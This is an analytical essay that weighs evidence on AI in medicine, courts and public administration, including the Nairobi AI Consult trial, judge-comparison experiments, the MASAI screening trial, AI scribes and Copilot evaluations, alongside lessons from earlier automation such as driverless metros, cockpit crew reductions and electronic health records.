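Medicine has better evidence of benefit in actual use. Penda Health tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it found no problem, yellow comes with advice the clinician may skip, and red interrupts the clinician to warn of a possible safety problem. The clinician makes every decision.

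In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. They randomly gave some clinicians an AI decision-support tool and left the others to work as usual. Independent doctors then reviewed the records of several thousand visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

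These reductions are useful, and because they came in a busy service with real patients, they are much stronger evidence than an exam score. They also took work, because early on clinicians often finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. This became roughly half as common after Penda coached its staff and followed up on how they used the tool. Another clinic chain that bought the same model but skipped the coaching might get much less out of it.

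But the study did not establish that patients recovered better. When staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real, it would mean about one more recovery for every 200 visits, which is worth having from an inexpensive tool. The tool may have helped a few patients, but most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so such a benefit would be hard to detect. Alternatively, many of the errors the tool prevented may have had no effect on recovery, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, which matters for other reasons.

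The error counts have weaknesses too. The reviewing doctors worked from written records, and a tool that reads notes gives clinicians a reason to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement could come from better notes rather than better care. OpenAI staff also helped run the study of their company's model. Random assignment and outside reviewers reduce that worry, but an independent repeat that measured serious illness and death would be stronger evidence.

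The Nairobi results also don't show what would happen if the AI treated patients alone. A clinician examined each patient, decided what to write in the notes that the tool read, and judged which of its warnings to ignore.

### Following the law and judging well

Courts have no equivalent of the Nairobi study. The best-known comparisons of AI systems with judges are experiments using prepared case files, so they are closer to an exam.

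In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. In the case's four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which should have made no legal difference, and precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The judges' decisions shifted with sympathy for the defendant, and precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and did not shift with sympathy. Law students in the earlier experiment decided more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

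Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a different experiment, in which 61 federal judges had worked out which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. GPT-5 always reached the answer that the experimenters considered legally correct, while the judges reached it about half the time.

One reading is that the model is the better judge. People in the same legal position should get the same result, and a defendant shouldn't do worse because the judge finds him unpleasant. The war crimes experiment supports this reading quite well, because the personal details were chosen to have no bearing on the legal question, and it is hard to call a judge wise for being swayed by them.

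The other reading is that judging includes knowing when a rule shouldn't settle the case. The precedent in the war crimes file was fairly weak, and an experienced judge might reasonably have given it little weight. Some of the judges in the car accident experiment were applying a flexible standard instead of a strict rule. A standard is meant to leave room for judgement, so an answer that differed from the experimenters' was not always a clear mistake.

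*Bowles v. Russell* shows why lawyers disagree about this. A federal judge told a prisoner that he had 17 days to file an appeal, when the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed within the judge's deadline but after the legal one. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. The majority held that courts cannot make exceptions to a time limit set by statute, and the dissenters thought it deeply unfair to punish someone for trusting a judge. All nine justices knew the rule and the facts. Whether a test would have failed the majority or the dissenters depends on whether it counted strict application or fairness as correct.

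The experiments therefore can't settle whether strict rule-following is better judging, because anyone scoring the decisions has to take a position on that first. They show that recent models can apply a clear rule to a clear case file very consistently. That could be valuable for routine disputes, where inconsistency is often the main injustice. The results are weaker evidence that models would judge hard cases well, since the responsiveness to people that misled judges in the war crimes experiment might also help them notice when applying a rule would produce a result its drafters never intended. The human samples are also small. Thirty-one judges split across four versions of a case is only about eight per version.

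Even a perfect answer key would cover only part of a judge's job, leaving aside whether a machine may lawfully do it. The files in these experiments were complete, with the facts settled and both sides' arguments written out. A trial judge also has to decide whether a witness is lying, help a tenant without a lawyer explain what happened, and choose between hearing an urgent custody case today and finishing the trial already under way.

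### A full ward

Hospitals have to choose who gets a bed every evening. Suppose a 20-bed ward has one bed free and three people waiting in the emergency department need it. Suppose also that an AI system has correctly diagnosed everyone on the ward and everyone waiting, and can accurately predict each person's chance of dying or suffering serious harm tonight.

| Patient | Risk without the bed | Risk with the bed | Reduction |
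|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 70, dying of cancer | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Woman of 84 with pneumonia | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Man of 30 with a diabetic emergency | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

A rule that put the sickest first would give the bed to the man with cancer, and the bed would barely change his chances. But he may die tonight, and without the bed he would die on a trolley in a corridor with strangers walking past. The predictions don't measure how much it matters to spare him and his family that. Someone has to decide how much it matters compared with another patient's survival.

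Giving the bed to the man with diabetes seems to prevent the most harm, but he needs checking every hour, and one of the three night nurses has just called in sick. If looking after him raised the risk to each of the other 19 patients by one percentage point, the ward would add 19 points of risk to save 15. It might be safer to give the bed to the woman with pneumonia and find him a place in a unit with more nurses. That unit may also be full, so a senior nurse phones around and perhaps persuades a colleague to move a patient.

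A patient on the ward could go home and free a second bed, but he lives alone, and the day doctor promised his daughter that he could stay until she arrived in the morning. If the doctor forgot to mention this at the handover, the night team may send him home to an empty flat. A system that reads only the medical record would make the same mistake. Then at eight o'clock an ambulance brings in someone sicker than all of them, and the plan has to change.

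A better diagnostic model would not solve these problems, because none of them comes from a wrong diagnosis. Software could still help a lot by forecasting discharges or finding beds elsewhere. But to show that software could run the ward, researchers would have to compare whole wards over many weeks, including nights when staff were missing. They would also have to follow the people left in the corridor and those sent home early, because a system could make the ward's results look better by keeping the most difficult patients out.

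## Productivity in trials of AI

Software that can't run a hospital ward might still help staff treat more people by raising productivity. In a public service, productivity means output of constant quality per unit of input. For a breast screening clinic, output could be the number of women it screens at a given level of accuracy. Inputs include the radiologists' hours, the scanners, the software licence and the technicians who keep everything working.

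Claims about AI often rest on one of three figures other than productivity. Time saved on a task is how much sooner a worker finishes it. Throughput is the number of cases a service completes in a given period, whatever their quality or cost. A cash saving is money the service no longer spends. If a doctor finishes her notes 20 minutes early, she has saved time, but the clinic's throughput rises only if she sees another patient in those 20 minutes. Even then, productivity may not rise if she starts missing things because she is rushing. The clinic saves no cash unless it pays for fewer hours or avoids hiring someone.

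### Speeding up part of a job

AI usually speeds up some of a person's work and leaves the rest alone. Suppose it lets someone do a share *s* of their work *k* times faster. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes:

new total time = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The first term is the work that AI doesn't affect, and the second is the part it speeds up. The total can't fall below 1 − *s*, however large *k* becomes.

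Suppose a radiologist spends 30% of her 40-hour week reading screening mammograms. Software that cuts this reading by 44% would free about 13% of her week (0.30 × 0.44), or roughly five hours.

The 30% in that example is generous. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, where two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Reading took up only 9% of the radiologists' working time, even assuming a full minute per reading, when the recorded median was 25 seconds. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free 4.5% of their time, or 3.3 full-time posts across the country. That is about a fifth of a post at each centre, so hardly any centre could manage with one radiologist fewer.

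Even this small gain could disappear if the AI reader led clinics to recall more women. When a mammogram looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests, which take a radiologist about an hour. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens. Hovda and colleagues calculated that a rise to 5.5% would take up more time than the AI reader saved, and on their figures the break-even point is a little under 5%.

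### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence of a productivity gain comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

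In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the image. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each mammogram with a low or intermediate score, and two read each one with a high score. Radiologists made the final decision about whom to recall. The software decided by itself who got a second reader, which was a small delegation in a system that otherwise only advised.

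*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That is 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a cut of 45%. The trial reported a very similar reduction in reading workload in 2023, 44%, so that figure appears to reflect the number of readings rather than the hours spent on them. Low-risk images may be quicker to read, so the saving in hours could be somewhat smaller.

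Fewer readings raise productivity only if the screening stays as good. The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
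| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a fixed margin, which the researchers set at 20%. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the test for non-inferiority.

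Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), 82 with AI support and 93 without. This is true of the women in the trial, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial supports the claim that AI-supported screening leaves few if any extra cancers undetected, but it doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers.

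The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing because it was statistically significant. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Critics of screening worry that the extra detections include slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, and a test that finds more of these will look more sensitive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the extra detections as a benefit because most of the cancers were small and invasive but hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That interpretation is reasonable, but a two-year follow-up is too short to show whether fewer women die.

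MASAI measured the quality of screening as well as the workload, which most studies of AI at work don't do. Quality held up or improved while radiologists did 44% fewer readings, so the same number of readings could cover nearly 80% more women. Productivity over a radiologist's whole week also depends on how they use the time saved. In a statement quoted by HealthDay (2026), Gommers said that this time "might shorten the waiting times for patients" if radiologists used it for other clinical tasks. The trial's published results don't include waiting times, so they don't show whether this happened.

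### Taking notes for doctors

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In the simulated primary care visits that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes, doctors spent 36% of the visit on notes when they wrote them by hand and 11% when they used a scribe. If the rest of the visit had taken as long as before, visits with a scribe would have been more than a quarter shorter. They were shorter on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps the simulation was too small to detect a real change, or perhaps doctors and patients used the saved time to talk.

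Randomised trials have mostly found that AI scribes make doctors' work less draining. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, identifies two such trials as the best evidence on scribes. In one of them, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two commercial scribes or to work as usual. Doctors with either scribe reported a significantly lower workload, and exhaustion from work also fell. But when the review pooled results on documentation time, its estimate ranged from a large reduction to a moderate increase, so scribes may ease doctors' workload without saving them time.

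Larger studies without random assignment suggest that doctors save some time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 American clinicians who adopted AI scribes with several thousand who didn't. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13 fewer minutes using the electronic record overall. The difference may be chance, or adopters may have used a little of the saved time for other work in the record. Thirteen minutes is just under 3% of eight hours, and in many clinics it is too short for another appointment.

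Moura and colleagues found a larger effect with a service that combined AI with human scribes. *Large Language Models in Surgery* reports that "financial productivity" rose by 12.1% within 50 days. Money is a poor measure of output, though, because a clinic can earn more either by seeing more patients or by using fuller notes to justify higher bills for the same visits. The human scribes are also an input that somebody has to pay for.

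### Judges in Québec

The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) covers 22 volunteer judges who used nine AI tools between December 2025 and March 2026. The tools could polish a text, translate it, or find an article of the Civil Code. The court configured them to refuse requests to draft judgments or interpret the law, and told judges not to enter confidential information about their cases. These limits make sense for a first trial, but they excluded much of a judge's work, so *s* was small from the start.

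The court staggered access to the tools. One group had them throughout, another lost them before the end, and a third started late. The court had also planned a control group of judges without the tools, but dropped the idea because weekly meetings and individual support for the participants took too much effort. Any calculation of productivity would have to include that support as an input.

In the final survey, 16 of 19 judges said they had done certain tasks more efficiently with the tools. After two months, 76% of the 17 who responded reported moderate or significant time savings, but the court also says that 65% felt their workload hadn't changed. Both can be true, since a judge who revises a paragraph faster may move on to the next file.

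The pilot came closest to testing whether the tools mattered when six judges lost access to them. Only two noticed a gap in tasks they had been doing with AI. The court attributes this to the judges not yet having come to depend on the tools. The tools may also not have been saving them very much, and six people are too few to tell. The pilot is evidence that judges find these tools acceptable and sometimes handy, but it provides almost no evidence about productivity, because the court didn't measure whether judges decided more cases or decided them sooner.

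### Copilot in the British civil service

The British government wants to save £45 billion a year by raising public sector productivity, and AI is central to the plan (Horton, 2025, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Much of civil servants' office work resembles the paperwork in hospitals and courts. Three evaluations of Copilot show how much estimates of its effect on productivity depend on the method.

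The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave Copilot to 20,000 employees in 12 organisations for three months and reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from a survey of 7,115 users, who each picked one of several ranges, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range and averaged the results. They did not time any tasks, and people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them another way.

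The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without Copilot. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this figure more credible, but the times were still the staff's own estimates. The department also hadn't assigned licences at random, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the adjustments missed.

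The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined the time savings more closely. Three hundred users kept diaries, estimating how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. If a user discarded Copilot's output, or did a task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This adjustment reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

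The evaluators then watched six staff with Copilot and five without it do short tasks. An analyst who didn't know which staff had Copilot scored the results out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
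| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

There were so few participants that one unusually slow or skilled person could change a whole row of results, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. Saving time is a productivity gain only if quality stays the same, and although Copilot users made slides almost eight minutes faster, their slides were much less accurate. The Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which users believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis.

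The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues who worked alongside Copilot users hadn't noticed an improvement. The evaluators say that productivity gains were not a key aim and that they collected little data on them, so the evaluation may have missed them. Still, the finding shows that a department can record hours of savings per task without being able to identify any extra output.

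### Where the saved time goes

Checking the machine's work takes up some of the time that AI saves. If AI speeds up a share *s* of a job by a factor of *k*, and checking takes a share *c* of the original time, the new total is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* + *c*. Suppose a law clerk spends 40% of her week drafting and AI doubles her drafting speed. That should free 20% of her week, but if checking the drafts takes 12%, she gains only 8%. Nearly half of the Québec judges said that the tools' answers needed significant verification. In the Department for Business and Trade, Copilot users reported that checking took longer than usual in 30% of cases for slides, but less time in about half of cases for emails. An institution can lower *c* by checking less, but reviewers may then let more errors through.

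Demand can also grow. In a mild example from the diaries, staff used Copilot for some tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Allowing for these tasks cut the average time saved on editing documents from 1.6 hours to 0.4.

The same effect could be much larger in courts, because litigants have AI too. Someone without a lawyer can use a chatbot to write a long complaint in an evening, then a reply to every response from the other side. But the other side still has to answer each document, and the court still has to read it, including any precedents the chatbot invented. Suppose software lets a judge deal with each filing in 20% less time, and the number of filings rises by 25%. The judge's total workload is then 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 times what it was before, so the backlog doesn't shrink.

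Counts of filings can't show how much chatbots have added to litigation, because it isn't clear from them which documents a chatbot wrote or whether the person would have sued anyway. Growth in AI-written filings wouldn't be entirely bad, since some of the people filing them have good claims that they previously couldn't afford to bring. If a court decides 25% more cases equally well with the same staff, its productivity has risen by 25%, even if the judges feel just as busy and the queue is no shorter. But if most of the new documents are padding or repetition, the court reads more to resolve the same number of disputes.

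Bottlenecks also reduce the savings from AI. A service can't complete cases faster than its slowest stage, so speeding up another stage mostly lengthens the queue for the slowest one. Faster mammogram reading won't get a woman her operation sooner if she is waiting for a surgeon. At MASAI's detection rates, AI-supported screening would send about 140 more women per 100,000 for treatment, which would benefit most of them but require more of surgeons' time. A judge who finishes her reading early can't start the trial sooner if no courtroom is free until next month. Similarly, getting a new routing plan in half the time doesn't give a traffic manager more runway capacity. The flying minutes that the FAA attributes to SMART are savings for airlines, not extra output per controller. Savings from earlier automation in metros, cockpits and health records also depended on what the rest of the organisation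 did.

### Better work instead of more work

The time AI tools save may go into better work, which a count of patients or judgments won't capture. A doctor who isn't typing, for example, can look at the patient. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which followed 263 American clinicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, and the clinicians reported giving patients more of their attention. The study had no randomised control group, so some of the drop may reflect the novelty. But if a scribe keeps even a few exhausted doctors from quitting, the hospital gains something that a 30-day count of appointments wouldn't show. Much of the time scribes save is also in the evening, when doctors finish their notes at home, so a hospital that counts only scheduled hours will miss it.

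MASAI also supports the reply, since screening was more sensitive in the AI group. Hovda and colleagues concluded that the main benefit of AI in reading mammograms might be better detection rather than saved time.

Claiming that AI improved the quality of work requires measuring that quality. MASAI counted cancers. The Department for Work and Pensions asked staff to rate their own work, and Copilot users rated theirs about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did. People who enjoy a tool may well think better of what they make with it. A court could instead compare how often higher courts overturn decisions made with and without AI, and a clinic could have outside doctors review records for errors, as the Nairobi study did.

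The appeal to quality also weakens the financial case. Staff in the Copilot trials said they spent the time they saved on strategic work, training or, in some cases, a lunchtime walk. All of these may be worthwhile, but none reduces the wage bill. A health ministry can use an hour saved by a radiologist to shorten the queue, give patients more time or cut paid hours, but it can't count the same hour towards all three.

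## Productivity from earlier automation

AI trials have mostly lasted months, which is too short to show whether a service will reorganise around a tool. Metros, airlines, air traffic control centres and hospitals all automated important work before modern AI, and some have decades of results. This evidence concerns conventional machinery and software, so it is of little use for judging what an AI model can do, but it is much more useful for working out what else has to change before a capable machine saves money.

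### Driverless metros

On an unattended metro line, trains start, stop and open their doors with no staff on board. This is about as close as public transport gets to a system that acts alone. Like a hospital or a control room, a metro can kill people when it fails, and its passengers can't take over. But a train on its own track can only speed up, slow down or stop, and stopping is usually safe, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a patient who gets no treatment may die.

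In *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed metro operators and analysed data from 23 lines. They estimated that unattended operation could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The wage bill may fall by less, because some metros pay the remaining staff more. For example, if a line halves its staff and pays those who remain 20% more, its wage bill falls by 40%.

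Seven metros reported that lines built for unattended trains cost more to build. Two of them estimated the return on that investment at 10% to 15% a year. That is a good return for public infrastructure, but two metros' estimates of their own projects are weak evidence, and cities that expected a poor return probably didn't build such lines. Service seems at least as good on the automated lines, which ran up to 42 trains an hour and, according to limited data, may have been more reliable.

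Engineers achieved this by removing most of the things a driver has to look out for, rather than by building a machine as observant as a human driver. Tunnels, viaducts and fences keep cars and pedestrians off the track, and the signalling system keeps the trains apart. Many lines also have barriers along the platform edge, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them.

Barron, Canavan and colleagues (2018), in *Operational Impacts of Platform Doors in Metros*, studied 33 metro systems and found that platform doors add between 4 and 15 seconds to each stop, or between 80 seconds and five minutes over 20 stops. They still judged the doors a net benefit, largely because safer platforms also mean fewer delays.

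Converting an old metro line to driverless trains is slow. Paris spent about five years automating Line 1, its oldest, and finished in 2012. It installed platform doors while the line stayed open, and for about a year driverless trains shared the track with driven ones.

Research by the Community of Metros, a benchmarking group of metro operators, found that some metros put an attendant on every train of a line that can run without one. The attendants have other duties, so the line saves less labour than its technology would allow. The group's research on train drivers also found that drivers were more productive at metros with more flexible working-time rules, a gain that doesn't require automation.

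### From five crew members to two

In the late 1940s, a long-haul airliner commonly carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio let the pilots talk to the ground without a radio operator. Inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its movements, replaced the navigator in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, computers took over most of the flight engineer's monitoring of engines and fuel. Pilots' unions fought the removal of the flight engineer, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely.

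Flight crews, like air traffic controllers, make safety-critical decisions under time pressure and follow detailed procedures. But airlines reduced crew sizes largely by buying new aircraft that manufacturers had designed for smaller crews and regulators had certified. Hospitals can't reduce the number of nurses they need by replacing their wards in the same way.

Aircraft manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other sleeps. They aim to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now often carry extra crew so that everyone can rest. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using interviews, a survey and simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be as safe as keeping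 two pilots at the controls.

When one pilot flies while the other rests, the pilot flying might fall ill. In an earlier simulation study, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice, and the available sensors are less accurate than a fellow pilot. Once woken, the resting pilot can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulator scenario, the pilot flying made an error in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

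The manufacturers hadn't given Rutten and colleagues details of all the new systems they had in mind, so the finding applies to today's cockpits and doesn't rule out reduced-crew operations. EASA wants manufacturers to prove the new technology in cockpits with two pilots first. The agency has delayed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

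Rutten and colleagues assume that the legal limits on pilots' working hours will stay the same, and in that case they expect airlines to gain nothing financially. Even if the technology worked perfectly, airlines would still have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training.

Removing the second pilot is harder than removing the radio operator because much of the second pilot's job is watching the first. Some second checks in hospitals are hard to remove for the same reason. In breast screening, however, the second radiologist looks at the same image as the first and answers the same question, so software could replace most second readings in the Swedish trial.

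### Better tools for controllers

In 2011, NATS introduced iFACTS at its Swanwick control centre. The system predicts each aircraft's path up to 18 minutes ahead, shows the controller which aircraft may come too close to each other, and lets the controller test an instruction before giving it. It also replaced the paper strips controllers had used to track flights. iFACTS is the most direct precedent for AI in tactical control because the job is the same. But it only advises controllers, so its record isn't evidence of what would happen if software issued the instructions.

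NATS's own figure for the gain in capacity is around 15%, but capacity isn't the same as productivity. Suppose a sector that could take 40 flights an hour can now take 46, but airlines schedule only 38. The controller handles no more traffic than before. Productivity would rise only if NATS handled more flights or merged sectors so that fewer controllers covered the same airspace.

Eurocontrol tracks productivity more directly by dividing traffic by the hours controllers spend on duty. It measures traffic in "composite flight-hours", which combine hours of flight with a weighted count of airport movements. Before the pandemic, the European average was a little under one composite flight-hour per controller-hour. In 2020, European flights fell by about 55% and output per controller-hour fell sharply, even though controllers had the same tools. Demand affects this measure so strongly that a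 rise after 2011 wouldn't show how much iFACTS had contributed.

### The FAA's smaller staffing target

On 15 May 2026, the FAA cut its target for fully certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563 in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. It had about 11,000 at the time, so the lower target alone reduced the official shortage from roughly 3,600 controllers to 1,600.

The cut comes from a change in how the FAA calculates the number of controllers it needs. Controllers take leave, train and do other work, so the FAA has to employ more of them than it needs on duty. To allow for this, it used to multiply the number needed on duty by 2.14, and it now multiplies by 1.87. That change alone would lower a target by about 13%, and the actual target fell by 14%. The comparison is rough because the old target also came from a different staffing model.

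The FAA separately plans to meet the new target by having controllers spend more of each shift handling traffic. This "time on position" averaged 4.01 hours of an eight-hour shift in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. The agency says better scheduling could raise it to more than five hours, which would be enough to meet the target with its existing workforce. By simple proportion, 11,000 controllers would need to average about 4.6 hours to do the work of 12,563 at today's rate. They averaged slightly more than that in 2008, so the goal isn't unrealistic. But a spare hour at a quiet tower doesn't help a busy one in another state, and controllers need breaks from watching radar.

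AI has little to do with this. The FAA's plan mentions AI only for simulating and balancing traffic before the day of departure, although AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* lists AI among the reasons for the reduction.

| Part of the plan | Intended effect | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.87 instead of 2.14 | A lower target | None |
| Raise time on position from about four hours to five | More work from the same number of controllers | None stated; scheduling software can use conventional methods |
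| Simulate and balance traffic in advance | Smoother traffic and less workload | Yes, but the plan doesn't translate it into a number of controllers |

SMART belongs in the last row because it plans flights rather than shifts, which local managers still draw up by hand. According to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*, the FAA bought scheduling software in 2012 but never put it into proper use. The obstacle was therefore probably not inadequate software.

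The controllers' union, NATCA, objects to the model behind the new staffing target. The old target came from a model that the union and the FAA had built together, based partly on the views of managers at each facility. In 2025, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that the FAA return to an updated version of its own traffic-based model. *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the committee faulted the joint model because it could not forecast staffing needs from future traffic. NATCA replied in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) that the FAA's model was "the root cause of the staffing crisis" and that more than 41% of certified controllers were working ten-hour days, six days a week.

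The FAA spent $259 million on overtime in 2025, and the agency describes recent levels in its plan as far beyond reasonable. But The Spokesman-Review reports that between 2013 and 2023 the agency hired only two-thirds of the controllers it needed according to its models, so the shortage can't be blamed entirely on the models. The union has a stronger case for doubting the promised efficiency, because the FAA has lowered the target before showing that it can schedule people better. The agency has still kept its hiring goals of 2,200 to 2,400 trainees a year, so it isn't yet relying entirely on the new schedules.

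Working hours are also negotiated. Congress had tied part of a pay rise to efficiency, and *Senators Press FAA Over Controller Pay Raise* (Ryan, 2026) reports that two senators objected to making controllers' pay depend on greater "utilization". In October, the FAA and the union agreed on a 2.8% rise. AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* says the deal introduces time tracking and has local managers and union representatives write scheduling guidelines together. Writing guidelines jointly is slower than installing software, but the schedules are more likely to work if controllers had a say in them.

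### Electronic health records

In 2005, Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that electronic health records could save the United States more than $81 billion a year. They expected hospitals to lose fewer charts, repeat fewer tests and discharge patients sooner. The study received funding from companies that included sellers of such systems. It is probably the closest precedent for current forecasts about AI in hospitals, because it involved the same institutions and much of the same paperwork. The main difference is that an AI scribe can write the note, while a record system stores and displays what staff type.

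Two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones, revisited the forecast in 2013 and found that the savings hadn't arrived. Annual health spending had grown from about $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion, though it might have grown even more without the records. They found that one hospital's system often couldn't exchange data with another's. A doctor who can't see a scan from another hospital will order a new one, even if both hospitals have good software. Kellermann and Jones also attributed the shortfall to slow adoption, to many systems being hard to use, and to hospitals and clinics mostly keeping their old ways of working.

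The way insurers paid hospitals made this worse. When insurers pay for each service, a hospital that avoids a duplicate scan saves the insurer money but loses a fee, so it has little reason to redesign its work to avoid duplicate scans.

The original forecast of $81 billion was for *potential* savings, and it assumed that 90% of providers would adopt connected systems and use them well. Nobody met those conditions, which is a fair defense of the forecast. But meeting them was the difficult part, and politicians quoted the figure without mentioning them.

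Electronic health records also created work. In a 2016 study, Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors, who spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. AI scribes now save some of the time that these records added.

### Baumol's cost disease

Courts and hospitals would have a cost problem even if they wasted nothing. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described this problem in 1966, using the performing arts as their example. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did in Beethoven's day, but the musicians expect modern wages.

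If factories become 2% more productive every year, each worker produces twice as much after 35 years, and a factory can double wages without raising its prices. A court then has to roughly double its pay as well, or its clerks will leave for better jobs. If a case still takes the same number of hours, it now costs twice as much. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, but a country whose factories have doubled their output can afford more expensive courts.

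Using AI to make judges and doctors more productive would lower costs but wouldn't stop them from rising, despite some people's hopes. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work in a court case at no cost, making the case 40% cheaper. If people still do the other 60% and their wages rise by 2% a year, the cost will return to its original level in about 26 years. The case will still be cheaper than it would have been without AI, so the change is well worth making.

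To do that, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work each year. This is possible because models are improving quickly, and a task that needs a person today may not need one in five years. But some of the remaining work is hard to reduce without changing what people receive. For example, a frightened patient wants a nurse to stay for a while, and a parent in a custody case wants someone to listen.

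AI will also affect hospitals' costs through its effects on the rest of the economy. If it makes software firms and banks far more productive and they raise wages, hospitals will have to pay more to keep their staff, and their cost disease will get worse. If it replaces so many workers that wages stagnate, hospitals will find it cheaper to hire. AI could plausibly end the cost disease for a single function that it performs alone, such as screening eyes for diabetic damage. For a whole hospital or court, it seems more likely to lower costs one or more times while the upward pressure on them continues.

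### Conditions behind the successes

The metros and cockpits had several advantages that the health records lacked. They were controlled environments, where the machine had to handle only a limited range of situations. The operators also redesigned the work, so that a control centre supported each automated train and a two-person cockpit had its instruments within reach of two people. The change was also gradual, with airliners taking about 40 years to go from five crew members to two. These few cases suggest what helps, but they do not prove that it is enough, especially since successful projects are easier to find than abandoned ones.

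A hospital can control the conditions for a small task, such as the diabetic eye test, but an emergency department can't, because it has to accept whoever arrives.

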